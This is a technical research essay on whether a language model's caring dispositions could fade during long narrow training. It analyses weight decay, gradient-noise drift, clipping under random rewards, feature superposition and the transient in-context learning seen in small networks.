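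The 15 irrelevant inputs correspond closely to active but unrewarded features. But under FADE's equations, an input's decay rate doesn't change while the input is zero, so its weight keeps shrinking at the same rate as before. If developers used such a method in long training on programming, it could quickly erase readouts from features that represent people in story problems, while readouts from features that never switch on would fade more slowly.

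Ramesh and colleagues tested FADE only in small networks and applied it only to the final layer. In one test, the labels of handwritten characters changed at random every 2,500 images. FADE averaged 81% accuracy, only slightly more than the 80% from a well-chosen fixed decay on the final layer alone. The features for recognising shapes remained useful throughout, and decay probably helped by clearing outdated links from those features to labels. The equivalent for a disposition would be a model that still recognises distress but no longer responds to it.

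Han and colleagues studied a different benefit, *plasticity*, a model's ability to learn new things in later training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Models with more decay in pretraining learned the new tasks better, sometimes even when they had predicted text less well before fine-tuning. For reasoning tasks, the best λ among those tested was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140. With λ = 1.0 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, an unused weight would lose half its value in about 2,300 steps.

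A model that learns new tasks more readily might also lose old dispositions more readily, but Han and colleagues measured only how well their models learned. They also applied the extra decay during pretraining, when human text still exercised the dispositions. It would act on unused weights only if developers kept the higher setting when they later trained the model on narrow tasks.

### When decay would begin to matter

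Weight decay removes 10% of an unused weight once λ Σ η reaches about 0.1. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that takes about a million updates, more than 100 times the number in the longest reinforcement learning runs above. With λ = 0.01, it takes about ten million.

Higher learning rates would shorten this in proportion, but AdamW doesn't work well with them in reinforcement learning. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a half-billion-parameter model lost valid behaviour when trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. With the Muon optimizer at the same learning rate, the model kept working and its success improved. At that learning rate and λ = 0.1, about 35,000 updates would remove 10% of an unused weight.

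Continual learning, in which a deployed model never stops training, could also make decay matter. Suppose a model made one update a minute with λ = 0.1. An unused weight would lose half its value in 13 years at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, or in about two months at the starting rate of OLMo 2's mid-training. Eight rounds of mid-training like OLMo 2's would also halve any weight that none of them used. A developer could prevent this by setting λ to zero, or by including enough ordinary human text that the weights behind concern for people keep receiving a gradient.

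## Random drift in directions the reward ignores

Weight decay moves unused weights predictably towards zero. Gradient noise has no consistent direction, but its effects could still add up over a long run and change a disposition that has no effect on the reward.

### Where the noise comes from

Take again the model that sometimes adds a considerate remark to its code. Suppose it does so in 30% of attempts, half of all attempts pass the tests, and remarks make no difference to passing. Reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the average of 0.5, and makes what the model did more likely if the reward was higher and less likely if it was lower. If p is the probability of a remark, each attempt pushes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as follows:

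| Attempt | Share of attempts | Push on the log-odds of a remark |
|---|---|---|
| Remark, passes | 15% | +0.35 |
| Remark, fails | 15% | −0.35 |
| No remark, passes | 35% | −0.15 |
| No remark, fails | 35% | +0.15 |

The average push on the log-odds is exactly zero, but a single attempt typically pushes them up or down by about 0.23. Averaging over 2,048 independent attempts, the batch size of the Nemotron coding run, reduces this to about 0.005. The log-odds therefore take a small random step at every update, and the reward never pulls them back to their starting value.

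This noise arises only if both the habit and the reward vary between attempts. A tendency to comfort grieving people doesn't show in answers to sorting problems, so training on those problems neither pushes it in a direction nor adds noise to it, except through weights it shares with other behaviour. If the model passes every attempt at a problem, or fails every one, all the rewards equal the average and the problem contributes nothing.

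### How Adam enlarges faint noise

AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even faint noise can cause nearly full-sized steps. Suppose one weight receives gradient noise of about 10⁻³ and another receives noise of about 10⁻⁶. Plain gradient descent would move the first weight a thousand times as far as the second, but AdamW moves both by similar amounts. This stops only when the noise gets close to the small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that AdamW adds to the divisor.

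AdamW's smoothing makes each step smaller than the learning rate but also makes consecutive steps point in similar directions, and over a long run the two effects roughly cancel. Nakatsuka and Kubo summarize both effects in a factor c, which is about 1 for a weight that receives an update at every step and smaller for one that receives updates rarely.

A larger batch reduces gradient noise, but if a weight receives only noise, AdamW scales the noise back up and cancels the benefit. AdamW sets this scale separately for each weight. If a weight also receives strong gradients from programming, AdamW divides by their size, so any faint noise on that weight stays small.

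### Random steps against steady steps

After T updates at a constant learning rate η, a random walk typically moves a weight by cη√T, while a steady push moves it by ηT. The table compares the two for c = 1, leaving out weight decay.

| Training | Learning rate | Updates | Random walk | Steady push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 1B, mid-training | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 0 | 23,852 | 0.0066 | 0.88 |
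| OLMo 2 1B, part of pretraining | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 0.22 | 120 |

The last two steady pushes are hypothetical, since no real push keeps its direction for that long. A typical weight in a language model is about 0.02 to 0.05 in size, so random drift during reinforcement learning would change it by 0.2% to 0.5%, and a steady push would change it by 20% to 50%. Noise alone would take 100 million updates to move a weight by 0.01.

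In pretraining, noise can move a weight by several times its own size. One example is OLMo 2's embedding table, which was trained without weight decay and whose entries had a typical size of only 0.020 at the start. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that the table's growth matched the random-walk formula with c between 0.70 and 0.85.

The square-root law assumes that the noise in one update is independent of the noise in later ones, apart from the short-term correlation that c covers. If chance pushes kept the same direction for 100 updates at a time, the walk would cover ten times the distance. A consistent push of 1% of the usual step size moves a weight as far as the noise does over 10,000 updates, and further after that. In a long run, small but consistent effects of training are therefore a bigger threat to an unused disposition than pure noise.

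The law describes single weights, but behaviour can drift further than they do. Suppose a readout has 4,096 weights, with an input of length 1 spread evenly over them. Moving every weight by 0.0001 in an independent random direction changes the output by about 0.0001. If all those moves raise the output instead, it changes by 0.0064, which is 64 times as much. The noise on a habit is closer to this second case, because a batch in which attempts with remarks happen to do well pushes all the weights behind the habit in the direction that strengthens it.

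### Drift among equally good solutions

A trained network usually has many weight settings that work equally well, and noise can move it from one to another. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated how fast this happens in a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. One weight matrix turns the input into a hidden representation, and a second turns that back into the input. If the representation rotates and the second matrix rotates with it, the output stays the same, so the equally good solutions form a continuous surface in the space of possible weights.

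Pashakhanloo and Koulakov kept training the network on random examples after it had finished learning, and split its movement into two parts. Movement away from the surface makes the output worse, so the gradient corrects it, leaving a small *fluctuation* whose variance is proportional to the learning rate. Movement along the surface doesn't make the output worse, so the gradient doesn't correct it and it accumulates as *diffusion*. The hidden representation slowly rotates while the network's performance stays the same.

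In this network, the noise has no component along the surface as long as the weights lie exactly on it. A random example moves the network along the surface only when a fluctuation has already carried it slightly off. The squared distance per step is therefore proportional to η² for the step itself, times another η for the variance of the fluctuation, which gives η³. For random inputs with n independent dimensions, the diffusion rate is

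D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where γ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and the average squared angle of rotation after T steps is 2DT. With n = 10, γ = 0.04 and η = 0.005, a million steps rotate a representation by only about 0.1 degrees. With a learning rate ten times higher, the angle is about 4 degrees.

*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) extended the theory to other networks and learning rules. If the noise does have a component along the surface, diffusion scales with η² instead of η³. The considerate remark seems to belong to this faster case, because chance successes change the habit directly even when the model has nothing left to learn. In both cases, lower learning rates reduce drift more than they slow learning. If a developer halves η and doubles the number of steps, the mean squared drift falls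 by half under the η² law and by three quarters under the η³ law. Both laws come from simpler update rules than AdamW, whose rescaling could change them.

### What speeds drift up and slows it down

Pashakhanloo's main finding is that variation in the data which the task requires a network to ignore makes the representations of useful inputs drift faster. In one network, which learns to keep the m most variable dimensions of its input and discard the rest, the rate is approximately

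D = η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Here n is the number of input dimensions and λ is the variance in each discarded dimension, which the formula assumes is small. Doubling λ makes the drift four times as fast, and this drift disappears when λ is zero. Once this network is at a solution, an example changes its weights only if it contains both something to keep and something to discard. In programming, a story problem about people contains both.

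The effect also appeared in a small nonlinear network trained to output a position on a ring. Two of its eight inputs gave the position and the other six were noise. Between 1.25 million and 5 million steps of further training, the hidden units changed which positions they responded to, although the similarity between the representations of any two positions stayed the same. Stronger noise made the hidden representations change faster.

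With images of handwritten digits, drift was fastest in networks with an intermediate output size. A larger output gives representations more room to rotate, but it leaves less of the input for the network to discard. Drift stopped when the network kept every dimension.

Frequent use slows drift but doesn't prevent it. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov made one input more probable than the rest, and its representation drifted more slowly. According to their formula for large networks, an input that makes up half of all examples drifts about 46% as fast as the others. Similarly, experiments on the part of the brain that processes smells found that responses to familiar odours drift less than responses to unfamiliar ones. If the same is true of language models, a feature that programming tasks use often should be more stable than one they use rarely.

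### Readouts that drift along and readouts that don't

Rotating a feature doesn't harm a readout that training keeps correcting, but it can weaken one that training ignores. Suppose two readouts point in the same direction as a feature that represents what another person wants. One helps the model interpret programming requests, and the other leads to a caring response. If the feature rotates by 60 degrees during training on programming, the first readout rotates with it and still receives the full signal. The second isn't corrected, so its signal falls to cos 60°, or half its original strength. At 90 degrees, the second readout receives no signal, although the feature is intact and the model programs as well as before.

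Shared features therefore only partly protect a disposition. Training on programming preserves a shared feature but doesn't stop it from drifting away from the direction that an unused readout reads. The resulting loss should be easy to repair, because a little training on caring responses could realign the readout.

This scenario extrapolates from networks with a single task, and features in a language model have less freedom to rotate. Many layers write to and read from the same running total of activations, so a feature can rotate without hurting performance only if everything that the current training uses rotates with it. Weights also move very little in reinforcement learning. If noise moves every weight in a readout by 0.0001 and a typical weight is 0.04, the readout turns by at most about 0.14 degrees, which weakens a well-aligned signal by about three millionths. Large rotations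 are plausible in pretraining, but training on that text also corrects the readouts behind concern for people.

### How one of several equally rewarded habits can take over

Reinforcement learning can also produce drift directly in behaviour. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, eight with a considerate remark and eight without, and eight of the 16 pass. By chance, five of the passing attempts contain a remark and three don't. The update makes remarks slightly more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more of them, and later chance differences shift the rate from there. Two runs starting from the same model could earn the same average reward but end with remarks in 90% and 10% of answers. This resembles neutral drift in biology, where one of several equally useful gene variants spreads through a population by chance.

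Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate how random drift affects a choice between two options when a coin flip determines the reward. They measure how mixed the choice is by its entropy, which is highest at 50:50 and zero when the model always picks the same option. On average, noise lowers the entropy when the rarer option's probability is above 17.6% and raises it when the probability is below that. So noise tends to make an even choice lopsided, but in this simple case it doesn't tend to eliminate the rarer option.

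A habit whose probability is far from 50% can still last a very long time. If a remark has a probability of 1% instead of 50%, chance successes push its log-odds about five times less under plain gradient descent, and a given push changes its probability about 25 times less, so its probability moves more than 100 times more slowly. If the probability falls to one in a million, the remark will almost never appear in a batch of 2,048 attempts, and training has nothing to reinforce even if such remarks later become useful.

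Developers can counteract this drift by penalizing *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The penalty pulls a habit back towards its original frequency, but it acts only on the kinds of text that the model produces during training. Some training recipes omit the penalty, including those in the main experiments on random rewards.

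### Training a model on coin flips

Those experiments come close to a direct test of random drift, because they remove all useful information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with the GRPO algorithm. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers, here 16, and compares each answer's reward with the group average. In one version, every answer received a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

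Training with random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. Random drift alone should have changed accuracy unpredictably, but accuracy also rose when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. When the chance was zero, every answer received the same reward and the model didn't change.

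The model also changed how it solved problems. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, which it couldn't run. With random rewards, this share rose as high as 95.6%. Answers with code were correct 61% of the time, far more often than answers without, so using code more often would raise accuracy even if the model had learned no new mathematics. Several Llama and OLMo models wrote no code before or after training. Random rewards usually left the accuracy of such models flat or lowered it.

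### The explanation by clipping

Shao and colleagues traced the change to a safeguard in GRPO called *clipping*. The algorithm uses each set of answers for several updates, and clipping limits how far those updates can change a token's probability. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further upward pushes stop counting, but downward pushes still count. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the reverse applies.

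Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, and from then on it receives only downward pushes. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 102%. It can still fall to its lower limit of 68%, where it receives only upward pushes. On average, random rewards therefore favour tokens that were already likely.

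When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the average probability of the chosen tokens stayed roughly constant, and the use of code no longer rose consistently. In some runs without clipping, accuracy varied widely with the random seed, rising for some seeds and falling for others. Random drift should produce this kind of variation, because it doesn't consistently push separate runs in the same direction. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

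Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the higher accuracy. In their repeated runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell when clipping was used. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary random term in the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise partly cancels over many updates, while a consistent correction adds up. If the correction always pointed the same way and were one seventeenth the size of the noise, its total effect would match that of the noise after 17², or about 290, updates. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per training step, enough to reach that number within 40 steps. The repeated runs without clipping are harder to dismiss. They suggest that accuracy can rise for reasons other than clipping,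 or that it varies too much between runs to settle the question.

The two groups do agree that clipping narrows the spread of the model's answers. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, so clipping concentrated the model on answers it already favoured.

One proposed explanation for why strong models gain from random rewards is that most of their sampled answers are already correct, so mislabeling by random rewards does less harm. This helps explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve, because the average push from coin-flip rewards towards correct answers is zero however many answers are correct.

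### Memorized answers as the amplified habit

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the gains came mostly from test problems that Qwen had already seen in pretraining. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any.

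The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. The chat format of the MATH-500 test had also lowered Qwen's initial score, so part of the apparent improvement on that test came from the model adapting to the format.

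Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, raising its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training collapsed. This doesn't rule out memorization, because they acknowledge that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500. Their stronger evidence is that a smaller Qwen model, which may have seen the same problems, didn't gain as much, so having seen the test is probably not enough by itself to produce the gains.

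Wu and colleagues also accept that clipping favours likely tokens. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about whether clipping strengthened an existing habit of recalling memorized answers or an existing habit of reasoning in code.

### Random drift or a pull towards existing habits?

The rise in code use was most likely a pull towards a habit the model already had. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, code use no longer rose consistently. With clipping, accuracy also rose under several different reward probabilities, which is unlikely by chance alone. The runs without clipping are better evidence of random drift, although their gains and losses in accuracy don't show which habits changed.

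These experiments also show that small weight changes can alter behaviour, so they don't guarantee that a disposition has survived. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 300 training steps with eight updates each could move a weight by only about 0.0012 with typical AdamW steps, even if every update pointed the same way. That is about 3% of a typical weight, yet the share of answers with code rose by up to 30 percentage points.

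A useful reward can override clipping's tendency to make common behavior more common. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code also rose at first, then gradually declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. In training on programming, clipping could have a similar effect on considerate remarks. It would tend to make them rarer if they appear in only 2% of answers, even though they don't lower the reward, and more common if they already appear in most answers.

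## Features competing for limited room in toy models

The fourth way a disposition could fade is through competition for room. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the drawback of this overlap interference. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. Training that makes one feature clearer can therefore make another harder to read.

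### Measuring how much room a feature has

The allocated capacity of feature i is

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

where φ_i is the feature's vector and the sum runs over all features in the layer, including i itself. Masip and colleagues take this measure from Elhage and colleagues and from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022).

In a layer with only two features, whose vectors both have length 1, each feature's capacity depends on the angle between the vectors. At 90°, their dot product is 0 and each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0) = 1. At 60°, the dot product is 0.5 and each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

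A feature can also lose capacity while its own vector stays the same. In the table, the angle stays at 60° and the first feature's length stays at 1, while its neighbour's length increases.

| Neighbour's length | Capacity of the first feature | Capacity of the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

An inactive feature isn't completely safe even if it receives no gradient, because training can strengthen a feature that overlaps with it. But the formula counts every overlap, even between features that are never active together. If a programming feature doubles in strength but stays off when someone writes about a bereavement, it adds no noise to the grief feature in that conversation.

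The capacities of all the features in a layer can't add up to more than the layer's number of dimensions. Once they reach that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

### How training divides the room

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of n features into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the feature values, column i of W is the vector for feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1 (*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, 2025). Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

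Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of different importance and only two dimensions. The capacities in the table follow from the formula if all the encoded features have equal length.

| Sparsity | What the model learned | Capacity of each encoded feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features at right angles, three features dropped | 1 |
| 80% | The four most important features in two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 0.5 |
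| 90% | All five features in a pentagon | 0.4 |

The total is 2 in every row, so sparsity changes only how many features share the room.

Sparse features can share a dimension with little error. Suppose one feature is represented as +1 on a dimension and another as −1. If only one is active, ReLU removes the false signal for the other and the output is exactly right. Errors occur only when both are active, which is rare when features are sparse.

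For two features and one dimension, we can calculate when sharing is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that each feature is active, and let the second feature be I times as important as the first. Sharing the dimension costs an average weighted error of p²(1 + I)/6. Giving the dimension to the first feature and always guessing the second one's average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing is therefore better if

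p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

| Relative importance I | The pair shares if each feature is active in fewer than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% of inputs |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0 | never |

Scherlis and colleagues likewise found that the most important features get their own dimensions, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important may not be represented. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that even when all features are equally important, the best solution for some data and layer widths leaves some of them out.

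### When a feature's importance falls to zero

The bottom row of the table describes an unexercised disposition, whose features no longer matter to the training objective. What happens to each feature then depends on whether it is active and whether it has its own dimension.

If the second feature of an opposite pair is still active, it causes errors in the first whenever both are on. Training reduces these errors by shrinking the second feature's vector, and nothing counteracts the shrinking because the second feature's own accuracy no longer counts toward the loss. With long enough training, the feature would disappear completely.

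An inactive feature causes no errors, so training doesn't shrink it. But nothing in training keeps other features from using the same direction. A new feature, such as one for a programming library, could do so without increasing the loss, and the network would then confuse the two whenever the old feature became active again.

A feature at right angles to all the useful ones causes no errors, and it keeps its capacity even if it is active on every input. The toy model therefore predicts losses only where room is scarce. These losses fall between passive decay and active overwriting, because the reward penalizes the noise that a feature representing people adds to the features used in programming, but doesn't penalize concern for people itself.

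### Masip's experiments with known features

Masip and colleagues tested these ideas by training their feature-reader model on five tasks in a row. The model had to fit 80 features into 20 dimensions, so the average capacity could be at most 0.25. Each task had five readouts of its own and 100,000 examples, in which each feature was active 10% of the time.

In one condition, the tasks used separate sets of features. In another, all the features were active in every task, but each task's labels depended only on its own set. The second condition represents the case where features are active but unrewarded, and it produced the most forgetting. The old features became weaker and overlapped more. Adding readouts strengthened both effects.

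Masip and colleagues also varied how the new task used the old features, and scored forgetting from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When all features were active in both tasks, the score was 0.36 if the old features were uninformative for the new task, 0.33 if they predicted the opposite of what they had before, and 0.21 if they kept their role.

Much of this forgetting came from the readouts. When half of the features were shared and uninformative, the forgetting score was 0.26 with the old readout but 0.12 with a newly fitted one. When the features kept the same role, a new readout removed almost all the forgetting, because training had made those features stronger and the old readout was calibrated for weaker ones. When the tasks conflicted, a new readout still left a score of 0.16, even though the features had grown stronger. The new task had rearranged them so that they interfered with one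 another in ways a readout couldn't undo.

With extra layers in the encoder, shared but uninformative features lost most of their capacity. When the sets of features were separate, capacity fell only slightly, and the forgetting seems to have happened because features had grown too strong for their old readouts.

### Fading in a small vision transformer

Masip and colleagues then trained a six-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned two classes at a time, starting with dogs and trucks, and had a separate output layer for each pair. To track its features, the researchers used a *crosscoder*, a tool that finds a common set of features in several versions of a network. They followed the five features that mattered most to each task.

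Accuracy on the old tasks fell as the network learned new ones. The features stayed active throughout and didn't overlap much more than before, but their vectors became shorter. Weight decay didn't cause this, because the researchers had set it to zero. To test whether outdated readouts caused the drop in accuracy, they built new ones from the current feature vectors. The new readouts restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but helped very little on the others. The researchers concluded that fading was the main cause of the drop.

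It is less clear that the features faded because room had run out. As the equation for the feature-reader model shows, the gradient can shorten an active feature that the new task doesn't need, even when there is plenty of room. Training wider and narrower versions of the same network could separate the two causes, since scarcity should matter less in the wider ones. The layers nearer the input also gained capacity during training. One feature, apparently for flat surfaces such as floors, had faded from the last layer by the fifth task but was important in a middle layer, so the network hadn't lost the concept altogether.

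When Masip and colleagues gave all ten classes a common output layer, the features faded less but overlapped more. A language model also uses the same output layer for everything, so fading may not be the main form of loss in language models. The experiment was also small, and a crosscoder only approximates the features a network uses.

### Which overlapping features fade

Overlap alone doesn't determine whether a feature fades. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they knew in advance. In two of their settings, a fixed random network turned 50 features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and a second network compressed these signals into nine or five dimensions and sorted them into 25 classes. Each task used its own set of features. To measure a feature's strength R, they activated it alone and took the length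 of the resulting vector. They measured its overlap S by summing the squared projections of the other features onto its direction.

Sparser features overlapped more, as the toy model predicts. Overlap dipped briefly at the start of each new task and then grew again. The researchers fitted an equation for how R changes over time, and found that features faded fastest when they were weak and overlapped heavily. Strong features hardly faded even with heavy overlap, and features became more stable as more time passed since they first appeared in training.

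Allocated capacity combines these two measures as C = R²/(R² + S). A feature with R = 1 and S = 1 has a capacity of 0.5, and one with R = 3 and the same overlap has 0.9. So the features that faded fastest were those with little capacity already. If this carries over to language models, a feature for distress that appeared often in pretraining text should resist competition better than one the model had barely learned.

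The experiment may understate the risk to an unused disposition, because the researchers kept mixing examples from old tasks into training. They also measured the length of feature vectors, not the network's accuracy. The fitted equations varied between runs, but the pattern for weak and strong features was stable.

### How much room does reinforcement learning need?

A large pretrained model may have little unused storage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of capacity for each token of its training text, assuming about 30 bits per parameter. Experiments with synthetic facts suggest that networks can store only about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 0.2 bits per token. New features would then have to share room with old ones, and the risk to the old ones would depend on how much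 new material the training adds.

Reinforcement learning seems to add very little. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

new W = W + γBA

At rank 1, B is a single column of numbers, A is a single row and γ is a fixed scale. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this leaves about 3 million numbers to train, or 0.04% of the total. In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 training matched the accuracy of training all the weights. On a larger and harder set, a Qwen model learned almost identically with adapters of different sizes and with full training, and developed the same habits of backtracking and checking its work. *Tina* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with low-rank reinforcement learning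 could compete with leading reasoning models built on the same base.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the reward carries. Each attempt graded only pass or fail provides at most about one bit of information on what the developer wants. Training on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, for at most 5.3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could store 16 billion bits, about 3,000 times the maximum from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts.

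The geometry of a rank-1 update also suggests little crowding. In each of the Llama model's 32 layers, two of the adapted matrices write to the running total of activations, so the update adds at most 64 new directions to a 4,096-dimensional space. On average, a feature with an unrelated direction has only 1.6% of its squared length in the space they span.

But a model can change a lot without learning much from the reward. The rest of the update changes how strongly the model uses directions it already has, and doubling a neighbour's length is enough to cut a feature's capacity from 0.8 to 0.5. In the experiments with random rewards, which carried no information, the share of a Qwen model's answers containing code rose by up to 30 percentage points. The success of rank-1 updates shows that learning these skills doesn't require much room, but full training may still make larger changes. Large-scale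 displacement of old features is therefore unlikely, though any particular feature could still be displaced.

### Do most neurons have one job?

The toy models assume that networks pack unrelated features together, an assumption several researchers disputed in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate cases. By this count, about 90% of the cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

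Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, each neuron covered a broader concept rather than several unrelated ones. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, a shortage of room would blur distinctions between related concepts. A model might represent a grieving user and a user annoyed by an error message in the same way, and respond to both with a bug fix.

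*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim with tests on another Qwen model. Most neurons had a single or dominant function, though some had several unrelated ones. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

Larger models may have less internal interference. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. If two unrelated tokens used neurons independently, they would share about 38% of the neurons each needs in the small model and 22% in the large one. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which inneratom-ai takes as evidence against calling large models clean.

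Others doubt the broader claim. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

Features can still compete even if most neurons have only one function. The Llama model has about 460,000 neurons, and all of them write to the same 4,096 dimensions, so their outputs must overlap.

Neurons can also serve unrelated purposes at different times. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one neuron added the name "John" both when the subject was the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it was the authorship of the fourth Gospel. The toy model predicts this kind of sharing, since it does little harm if the two uses rarely coincide. Training on computer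 security could therefore change a neuron that the model also uses for the Bible.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Reuse reduces the need for new room, but it can also change functions that other behaviour depends on. They also found that most methods for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. If even deliberate attempts to remove knowledge usually leave it in place, training on unrelated tasks seems unlikely to remove it quickly.

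### What much longer training could change

At one bit per attempt, reinforcement learning would take a long time to fill a network. Filling 1% of the storage in an 8-billion-parameter model would take at least 160 million attempts, or about 78,000 steps at the Nemotron coding run's 2,048 attempts per step. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each.

Training on text can use up storage much faster than training on pass-or-fail rewards, because every token carries information. Text typically contains about one bit per token that a language model can't predict, so 160 million tokens could contain as much information as those 160 million attempts. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used 45 billion tokens, or at most 45 billion bits, while its 7 billion parameters could store about 14 billion bits. This comparison greatly overstates the demand, because most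 of that information doesn't need to be memorized. Still, Thinking Machines Lab found that small adapters ran out of capacity in supervised fine-tuning and fell behind full training. Competition for room is therefore more plausible when developers teach new skills by training a model on long solutions written by a stronger one than when they use pass-or-fail rewards.

A long run on narrow tasks also changes how often features are active together. In pretraining text, features for recursion and memory limits are rare, so they can share room with many others and cause little interference. In a run of only programming problems, they may be active in most inputs, and sharing then causes much more interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that features which are active often, matter a lot or need high accuracy tend to get cleaner directions. Programming features would therefore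 tend to grow stronger and move away from whatever else is active in the same problems, including features for the people in the story problems. A feature for grief that is never active would not be pushed out, but nothing would stop the growing programming features from overlapping with it.

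## Abilities that small networks learn and later lose

The toy models follow single features, but a disposition, like an ability, needs several parts of a network to work together. In several experiments, small networks learned an ability and then lost it during further training, even though it would still have given the right answers.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. For instance, a model given the input "blick: red, dax: blue, blick:" can continue with "red" even if "blick" and "dax" never appeared in its training data.

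Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight pictures with labels and a ninth picture whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead. Either strategy gives the right answer on every training sequence.

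Two tests separated the strategies. In one, the characters had the labels 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence, so only copying from the context could work. In the other, the last character didn't appear earlier in the sequence, so only memorized labels could help.

An earlier study had stopped the same training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked and then gradually declined, while accuracy from memorized labels slowly rose. The training loss fell throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed that the network was losing an ability.

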